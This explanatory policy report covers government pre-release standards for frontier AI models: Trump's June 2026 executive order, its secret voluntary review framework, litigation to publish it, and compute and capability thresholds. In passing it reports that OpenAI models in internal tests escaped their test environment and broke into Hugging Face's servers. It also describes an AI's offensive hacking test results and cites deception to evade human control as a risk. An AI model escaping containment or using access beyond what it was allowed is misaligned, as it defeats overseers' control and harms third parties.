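# Government pre-release standards for advanced AI models and the deadlines for setting them

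## What a pre-release standard is and how governments came to want one

A pre-release standard for AI is a government rule or request about what a developer does with a new model before other people can use it. It might ask or require the developer to give government testers access to the model, publish an account of its risks, notify a regulator before release, or wait for permission. In the United States, the main standard is a voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 (the June order), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. California, New York and the European Union have written duties into law, and China requires approval for some AI services.

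On his first day back in office, in January 2025, US President Donald Trump revoked a Biden order that required AI developers to report to the government. Sixteen months later he signed his own order on AI, after calling off an earlier signing hours before it was due.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any model has reached. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry, whereas a narrower system might only read X-rays. The most important example for this report is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American developer Anthropic introduced in April 2026. The frontier moves quickly, and by October the page that announced the model, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), had a note at the top about a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1.

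Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Some laws use it as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, whereas a model's abilities can be measured only once it exists. The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations. A data centre with a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second would take about eleven and a half days to reach it at full speed. Real training runs take longer because no data centre sustains its theoretical maximum throughout.

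Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek put online in January 2025, and run the model on their own machines. People can use a closed model only through a service that its developer controls. Mythos Preview is closed, and Anthropic's partners send it requests through Anthropic's own interface or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The difference matters for release rules because a developer can restrict or withdraw a closed model if problems appear after release, but it cannot recall weights that others have already copied. For an open-weight model, the check before release is therefore close to being the last one.

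A pre-release evaluation is a test of a model's capabilities and safeguards before people outside the developer can use it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, shows what such a test can contain. The institute first gave the model "capture the flag" exercises, which required it to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. The institute then tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

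The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The test is also a borderline case of "pre-release" testing. The general public could not use the model, but many of Anthropic's partner companies had been using it for several weeks when Anthropic announced it.

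### Four things a government can ask for

Access for testing means the developer lets officials use the model, usually with some technical help, before it goes on sale. The officials learn what it can do and may suggest changes.

A duty to publish documents is meant to inform the public. California's frontier model law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, their own account of how they assess and limit severe risks. Trump's White House criticized SB 53 in an earlier draft order, quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, as "a complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law".

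With notification, the developer gives an authority information, often in confidence. For example, it may report that it is training a model above a certain size, or what its own tests found. The authority gets only this information and may not have access to the model.

Approval, also called licensing or preclearance, means that the developer may not release the model until a public authority permits it. If the authority does not respond, the developer must keep waiting, whereas a developer that only has to lend its model to testers, publish documents or send in a notice can go ahead once it has done so.

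The four are easy to confuse, and American officials disagreed about which they wanted. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, drawing on the New York Times, described a White House in early May 2026 weighing a formal government review of new models, while some officials pressed for a system that would give the government first access but no power to block a release. In practice, access can work like approval, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to ignore a tester's objections.

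### Orders, statutes, rules and technical standards

The same demand can arrive in several legal forms, and for a developer the form matters about as much as the content.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* describes such orders as directives that require officials "to take or stop some action". An order binds agencies directly, but it affects companies only indirectly, when an agency uses a power that a statute has already given it. The president who issued the order, or the next one, can cancel it with a signature.

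A statute is a law that a legislature passes. It can bind companies directly and set penalties. Unless a court strikes down a federal statute, undoing it requires another law, which both houses of Congress must pass and the president must sign, or which Congress must enact over a veto. Congress could pass a statute on AI testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for legislators, describes their choice as one between voluntary engagement with industry and federal requirements for testing certain models before release.

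An agency rule, or regulation, falls between an executive order and a statute. An agency writes it under authority that a statute grants, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments, and it binds the companies within its scope. Repealing it usually means repeating the procedure, and anyone the change harms may sue. A rule therefore takes longer to make than an executive order and is harder to repeal.

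A technical standard describes how to do something, such as run a certain test or secure a model's weights. Standards bodies write them, and so do agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. A standard is not binding by itself, and its makers can revise it when they like. It gains legal force when a statute, rule or contract refers to it.

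On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), which used nearly all of these tools at once. It gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for testing AI models, and the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models. Another provision shows how a voluntary standard can become mandatory. The Department of Homeland Security was to incorporate NIST's existing guidance on AI risk into safety guidelines for power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure. Within 240 days of that, White House officials were to coordinate steps towards making some or all of the guidelines mandatory.

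### The 2023 order and what outlived it

The part of Biden's order most relevant to pre-release standards concerned "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that had at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets; and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition even if its developer added safeguards that stopped users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

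Because there was no agreed way to measure those abilities, the order used training compute instead. Until the Commerce Department set a better criterion, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies training such models had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who held the weights and how they protected them, and how the model had done in red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

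In the terms above, the order was a form of notification. Its reporting section required companies to hand over the results of relevant tests "on an ongoing basis", but it did not tie the reports to a release date or give any official the power to hold a model back. PPC Land, a trade publication, later overstated the order by saying it had required developers to run safety tests and share the results before public deployment.

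The US government arranged access to models separately, by agreement with developers. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small body that the Commerce Department had set up within NIST after Biden's order, announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after public release. It also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service notes that they also left out some frontier developers and made no provision for telling the public about the tests.

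Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day, less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. The revocation is one of 78 listed in the Trump administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Actions that agencies had already taken under Biden's order did not automatically end. Trump told his advisers to review them and rescind or replace them where appropriate. A second order three days later repeated that instruction for AI in particular, according to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence*.

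The institute survived the review, and on 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He attacked the old mission, saying that regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the tasks listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) differed much less from that mission than his language suggested. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The government had dropped compulsory reporting but kept voluntary testing, and American policy has stayed roughly the same since.

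### Mythos and the draft that Trump did not sign

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another flaw was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic did not plan a general release. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems before models of similar ability spread.

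On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). That Friday Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's own account emphasized that it was waiting until it had safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs. No law or published procedure covered the delay or any arrangement with the government about it.

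The White House began writing one. Meanwhile, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported in May that the Commerce Department had extended CAISI's testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new executive order was due to be signed on Thursday 21 May, with technology executives attending.

Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) gave the first account of the order's contents, reporting that developers would share their models with the government "at least 90 days before public release". The text that leaked two days later, printed in full in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, was milder. Developers could choose to give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners", meaning the organisations that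 get a model ahead of the general public. If a model were due to reach partners on 1 October and the public on 1 December, the government would have it by 2 September at the latest under the first account. Under the leaked text, the government's access would start no earlier than 3 July and could be as short as a week before the partners received the model. The draft also said that it should not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance.

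Trump called off the signing a few hours beforehand. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, adding that it might get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Politico, as cited by Gizmodo, his AI adviser David Sacks had argued to him the night before that companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the president "just hates regulation".

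Accounts differ on who else influenced Trump's decision not to sign the order. Axios reported that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk replied that Trump had talked to him only after declining to sign, and Meta said much the same of Zuckerberg, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*.

Some doubts were practical. An industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should have a leading role in work that usually falls to the government's cybersecurity agency and NIST, and whether Washington could share a model it had on loan for 90 days with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. Trump also faced pressure to sign, including from his own supporters. His former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had written to urge him to do so.

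Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days late and without a public ceremony. The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), kept the clause against licensing. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the text was largely the same as the leaked draft and that the one notable change was the shortening of the 90-day period to 30 days.

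## The June 2026 executive order and the framework made under it

The June order fills three pages of the Federal Register, and most of it concerns defending computer networks. Section 3, headed "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", deals with new AI models before release. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up a classified test for deciding which models the government should examine and to design a voluntary procedure for developers to show it those models early.

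### Section 3, clause by clause

Clause (a) calls for "a classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score and compare models. The process must measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and officials must determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not otherwise define. Because the process is classified, developers cannot look up the tasks or the threshold, whereas they could check their training plans against the compute threshold in Biden's order. The agencies may, however, share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". They must also "maintain" the process, which presumably means that they can move the threshold as models improve.

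Clause (b) calls for "a voluntary framework with AI developers" and lists what developers "would be able to" do under it. Under item (i), a developer could ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. Under item (ii), a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". That access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Developers have good reason to want these requirements, since a reviewer who copied an unreleased model could do its owner great harm. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that federal systems holding sensitive details of advanced models may themselves attract attackers.

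Item (iii) lets the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities might be among those who benefit, because Section 2 of the order directs officials to help them obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

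Clause (b) does not require developers to take part. It also leaves open what happens at the end of the 30 days, including whether officials must tell the developer what they found and what they may do if the results alarm them. The Congressional Research Service saw potential gaps in coverage if major developers declined to join, if officials defined covered models narrowly, or if the review was too short to reveal the risks. It also warned that participating companies might face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and their own test results.

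Clause (c), the disclaimer, rules out reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. It does not limit the authority agencies already have under statutes, which section 5 leaves intact. Ten days after the signing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, used such authority against two of Anthropic's models. Some critics therefore call the system licensing in all but name.

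### Who leads, who advises and who decides

Section 3 puts three cabinet secretaries in charge. The Treasury Secretary acts directly, the Secretary of War acts through the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Homeland Security Secretary acts through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense. It includes the NSA, an intelligence agency that also protects the government's most sensitive networks. CISA protects the government's civilian networks.

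These three must consult the White House Chief of Staff (through the National Cyber Director, whose office coordinates federal cyber policy), the president's assistant for science and technology, and the Secretary of Commerce (through the director of NIST). The officials consulted can give advice but cannot block a decision.

The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War. Neither the Treasury nor NIST is on that shorter list. The Federal Register text is not entirely clear on whether the director also applies the threshold to particular models. The director presumably does, since the order gives that job to nobody else.

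A memorandum that Trump issued on 5 June tells the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. This complicates the NSA's position, because the agency decides which models need review and is also likely to want to use them.

The order does not mention CAISI, which had made the government's testing agreements with developers. CAISI can contribute only through NIST, its parent, or as one of the unnamed "other agencies" with which the three leaders may coordinate. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. The article also described a fight inside the White House over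 who reviews the most powerful models and how much of that work the public sees.

In practice, two White House offices seem to do more than advise. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one source, that the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. According to Axios, the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The request came before the framework existed, and section 3 gives neither office a leading role.

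### The tasks and their due dates

The table lists every task in the executive order. Where a task involves several officials, the table lists those in charge but not those they must consult.

| Task | Responsible body | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the cyber defence of National Security Systems, the government's most sensitive networks | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July 2026 |
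| Prioritise the cyber defence of the Department of War's systems | Secretary of War | 2 July 2026 |
| Issue directives and guidance to protect civilian federal systems, expand AI-enabled defensive tools and widen access to them | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July 2026 |
| Form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry | Secretary of the Treasury | 2 July 2026 |
| Determine whether existing federal grants can fund AI tools that detect vulnerabilities | Office of Management and Budget | 2 July 2026 |
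| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August 2026 |
| Develop the classified benchmarking process and set the threshold for covered models | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the director of the NSA decides the threshold | 1 August 2026 |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August 2026 |
| Prioritise the prosecution of crimes committed with AI | Attorney General | None |

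The order gives both section 3 tasks to the same three departments, although the Congressional Research Service lists somewhat different agencies for the two. The order provides no new money for any of the work. The service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE, twelve days after the due date, although according to the announcement it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit filed to obtain records of GOLD EAGLE and the framework, points out that the White House named no participating companies, terms or legal authority for the clearinghouse. The programme appears to depend on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing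 Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. A senior official acknowledged at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if that law were not renewed.

### A finished framework that few people have seen

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Evidence that emerged in October supports the claim about the date. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) found the framework listed among records that the government had refused to release, as a seven-page Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July.

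Officials presented the framework to selected companies at the White House on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the attendees, along with some smaller companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google and reports that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. But Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself, so it is unclear how many of the companies knew what they were agreeing to.

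Accounts also differ on how much the leading developers knew beforehand. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. Semafor reported before the meeting, in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, that the same three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both reports can be right if the developers commented on an early draft but had not seen the final one. Forlini called the document under review a "current draft" and was not sure it was final.

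At the meeting, officials told the firms that the administration would not publish the framework. They also said they would hold a public event to promote it later in August, Semafor reported. The text was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. When Axios asked in August whether any allied governments might qualify as trusted partners, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

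### What briefed sources say about the review

Almost everything the public knows about the review procedure comes from people who attended the August meeting or heard about it from others, not from the text of the framework. Most of their accounts reached the public through one news outlet.

The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop*, which drew on multiple sources briefed on the meeting. According to them, the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, which can last up to 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models". The reviewers would come from various parts of the administration. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as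 close as possible to the ones they planned to release. The sources expected many companies with less advanced models to fall outside the framework.

Nolan also spoke to a person familiar with the briefing, who confirmed that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk." Her article relies on Axios, however, for the security measures.

The limit on employees is the hardest part to interpret. Nolan took it to mean that a developer's own staff would lose some or all access to their model while the government examined it. She found this striking because earlier proposals for governing AI had often neglected companies' internal use of unreleased models. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in the records suit, also refers to "company employees", but it cites Axios, so it is not independent confirmation.

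The employees could also be the government's. The order requires protections against insider risk and disclosure when the government receives a covered model. A developer that feared a reviewer might leak or misuse its model would want secure storage, access logs and restrictions on staff. The difference between the two readings matters to a developer deciding whether to volunteer. If its own engineers lost access for a month, it could not easily keep testing and repairing the model, whereas a restriction on federal employees would not interrupt that work.

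The list of withheld records gives some official evidence of how the government selects trusted partners. According to Bot Mutiny, 28 of the 30 records are messages to AI labs, nearly all emails, naming partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September. Officials were therefore approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework, which fits Semafor's report that the framework would probably mirror reviews already under way. Forlini gives two examples from that period: the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

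### The demands for publication

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which favours enforceable federal rules on AI, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included the consumer group Public Citizen, the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described the last two as conservative-leaning.

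The letter accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts of the framework. It asked for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, and argued that Congress needed them because it was considering its own rules for frontier models. It also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could help them influence regulation and entrench their own models.

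Protect Democracy had already gone to court. On 7 August it sent requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for records and sue if the agency does not provide them. The requests went to the National Cyber Director's office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, BIS and the Treasury, the only section 3 leader to receive one. Protect Democracy asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the framework, along with the same information about GOLD EAGLE. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Protect Democracy (2026) also asked each agency to list anything it withheld and its reasons for withholding it.

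The agencies made little progress on the requests in August. The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources for the search. The Office of Science and Technology Policy told Protect Democracy to deliver its request by other means, while BIS and the Treasury did not acknowledge theirs within ten days. On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the court to order them to finish their searches by 15 September and to produce the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. It argued that the information would soon lose its value because developers released new models every few weeks or months, and each might go through a review that no outsider could check. Josh Becker, a California state senator, was among those who filed statements in support. His colleagues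 were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal framework.

The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy limited the request to the framework's text, the terms for AI companies joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also mentions an agreement between the parties that month.

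On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office, writing for all four agencies, told Protect Democracy in a letter that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages, that it was withholding every page, and that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The framework accounts for seven of the pages and the messages about trusted partners for 46. The remaining seven are a draft executive order dated 24 May, three days after Trump called off the first signing. The government offered this draft as its record of the legal authority for both programmes. The index sent with the letter listed no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

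### The reasons for secrecy and the reasons against it

Until then the administration had said little about why it had not published the framework. The official who spoke to Axios on 3 August said the administration was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. The White House declined to comment to Axios the next day and did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons. Axios noted that the order does not require officials to publish the framework.

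In the October letter, the government cited three exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act for the framework itself, covering national security, information that another statute protects (here the 2015 information-sharing law), and internal deliberations and legal advice. It wrote that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". For the messages about trusted partners, it cited the first two exemptions and one for confidential business information, because it had drawn the partners from customer lists it had received in confidence.

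The argument about partners is plausible. Rivals would like to see a developer's customer list, and attackers would like to know which organisations hold a model that is unusually good at hacking. The case for withholding the whole framework looks weaker. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified, and Protect Democracy concluded the same because the government had shown it to private companies. Either the remark was careless or officials classified some of the text later. If the framework mentions the secret threshold, that would justify deleting those passages but hardly all seven pages.

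The exemption for deliberations also fits the framework poorly, since it mainly protects the drafts and advice that precede a decision, and the White House had described the framework as complete. The government can partly answer this objection because the exemption also covers presidential communications, which can include final documents.

Critics have objected to the effects of secrecy as well as its legal basis. Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, that a company left out of the framework cannot find out why, and that the public cannot tell whether officials choose partners on merit or out of favouritism. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) adds that the administration has a record of using regulatory power to play companies off against one another. Representative Lori Trahan, who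 co-sponsored a bill to put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led framework, told Nolan that the work belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

Another objection is that the government's secrecy hinders independent safety research. In July, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside research groups published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy contrasts these accounts with the government's secrecy. Because independent evaluators cannot know whether the official review tests for such behaviour, they might repeat the government's work or miss a problem they assume it has covered.

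Secrecy could also undermine the administration's own aims for the framework, because the review is voluntary and depends on developers choosing to take part. Semafor reported industry concern that firms without a briefing might stay out because they did not know enough about the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, raised a similar objection to "secret, voluntary rules". The administration could address part of this concern by briefing more companies in private, and the official who spoke on 3 August said it was already talking to "many more" than the three leading developers. But private briefings would not help Congress, outside researchers or those companies' customers.

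The court can examine the withheld records in private and order the government to release all or part of them. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds for withholding them.

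## Which models and which releases are covered

The seven withheld pages presumably define which models the government wants to examine. Without them, a developer has to rely on the June order, which leaves coverage to be determined by a classified test, and on press accounts of the August briefing. On 13 October, Conner still listed the framework's coverage as an open question. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have published their criteria for which models are covered.

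### Thresholds for models and developers

A rule can pick out models by what they can do, how much computation went into training them, or the size of the company that makes them. "Systemic risk" in the table is the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

| Rule | What it covers | How a developer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The June order | Models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold | Ask the government |
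| The framework, according to people briefed on it | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks | Ask the government |
| The EU's AI Act, tier for models with systemic risk | Models trained with more than 10^25 operations, unless the European Commission accepts that a particular model poses no such risk; other models that the Commission designates | Estimate training compute, or wait for a designation |
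| California's SB 53, "frontier developers" | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Estimate training compute |
| California's SB 53, "large frontier developers" | Frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Estimate training compute and check the accounts |

### Measured capability

The June order relies on measured capability, the most direct of these tests. Such a test can cover a small, cheap model that is good at hacking and exclude a huge one that is good only at translation. But the classified benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would stay below the threshold.

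Capability is also hard to measure early. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when testers have the most trouble detecting them. It also warns that if a legal duty begins when a developer discovers a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look. The June order weakens that incentive because government officials do the assessing, but a developer can still avoid an official finding before release by not asking for one.

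The order lets developers ask about a model that is still in development, and Axios reported that companies wanted answers at that stage. But officials prefer nearly finished versions, so a firm answer may come only weeks before launch. Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the Bush administration, thought nobody had a good understanding of what would get a model into trouble.

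The government could reveal more without disclosing its test. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) draws a comparison with export controls on encryption, for which officials have published thresholds for decades, such as key length in bits, while keeping their assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants officials to publish the categories of capability that lead to a review, so that developers can predict the outcome before training ends. An exact score might tempt developers to stop just short of it. A description in words, such as the ability to take over a defended company network without human help, would be harder to exploit, and most developers could still tell whether their models would be reviewed.

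The framework seems to add a relative test to the order's fixed one. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls "frontier" a "moving relative benchmark", and "state-of-the-art" moves in the same way. The phrase describes a model's rank, but the danger depends on what the model can do. Mythos Preview was state of the art in April 2026, but an equally capable model released a year later might not qualify, even though it could attack the same kinds of systems. A fixed threshold has the opposite problem, because it covers more and more ordinary models as the field improves.

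*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cites people familiar with the framework who said it concerned models with state-of-the-art performance in cybersecurity and hacking, as judged by benchmarks. They expected it to affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, might not have to submit their models. The same people thought developers and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. Companies in second or third place therefore have the hardest time predicting whether their models are covered.

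### Training compute

With compute thresholds, developers know much earlier whether a model will be covered, since they know roughly how large a training run they are paying for. A training run in the data centre imagined earlier, at 10^20 operations per second, would pass the EU threshold after about 28 hours and California's after about eleven and a half days.

Neither number marks a known point at which models become dangerous. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, also used 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe that figure as a rough proxy, which the bill's supporters chose in order to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. The same month, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A far smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the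 threshold. Such models also improve when they use more computation to answer each question, which a training threshold does not count.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers models that are not at the frontier. If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million. When a dollar buys ten times as many, the same run costs $10 million and still meets the threshold. California legislators tried to address this in SB 1047 by also requiring that the computation cost at least $100 million.

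Developers and regulators also have to agree on which training operations to count. Training has a long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and a later stage, in which the developer adjusts its behaviour and teaches it to reason. The later stage used to take about 1% of the total operations. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put it at 10% to 20% and expected it to grow. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations in the first stage. The total is about 9.1 × 10^25, below California's threshold, if the later stage makes up 1% of it, but 1.125 × 10^26, above the threshold, if the later stage makes up 20%.

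SB 53 counts both stages. The recitals of the EU's AI Act, which explain how to read its articles, also count computation used to generate artificial training data, but SB 53 does not mention it. Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned that jurisdictions might answer such questions differently, and that companies near a threshold might arrange their training to stay below it. They also raised harder questions, such as whether a new model should count if it is trained below the threshold but uses a more efficient design that the developer discovered with a model above it.

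The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, which reduces the risk of missing an efficient but dangerous one but also removes some of the certainty that makes a compute threshold attractive. De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk" and would combine it with tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for major changes after the first stage of training. That seems the best use of compute, because developers can anticipate a review and officials can still drop a model that turns out to be harmless. However, a compute screen would still miss a model like o1-mini.

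### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead of the model. Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after co-writing the paper, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company can tell from its own budget whether it is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a company-based threshold to need fewer updates than a model-based one, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

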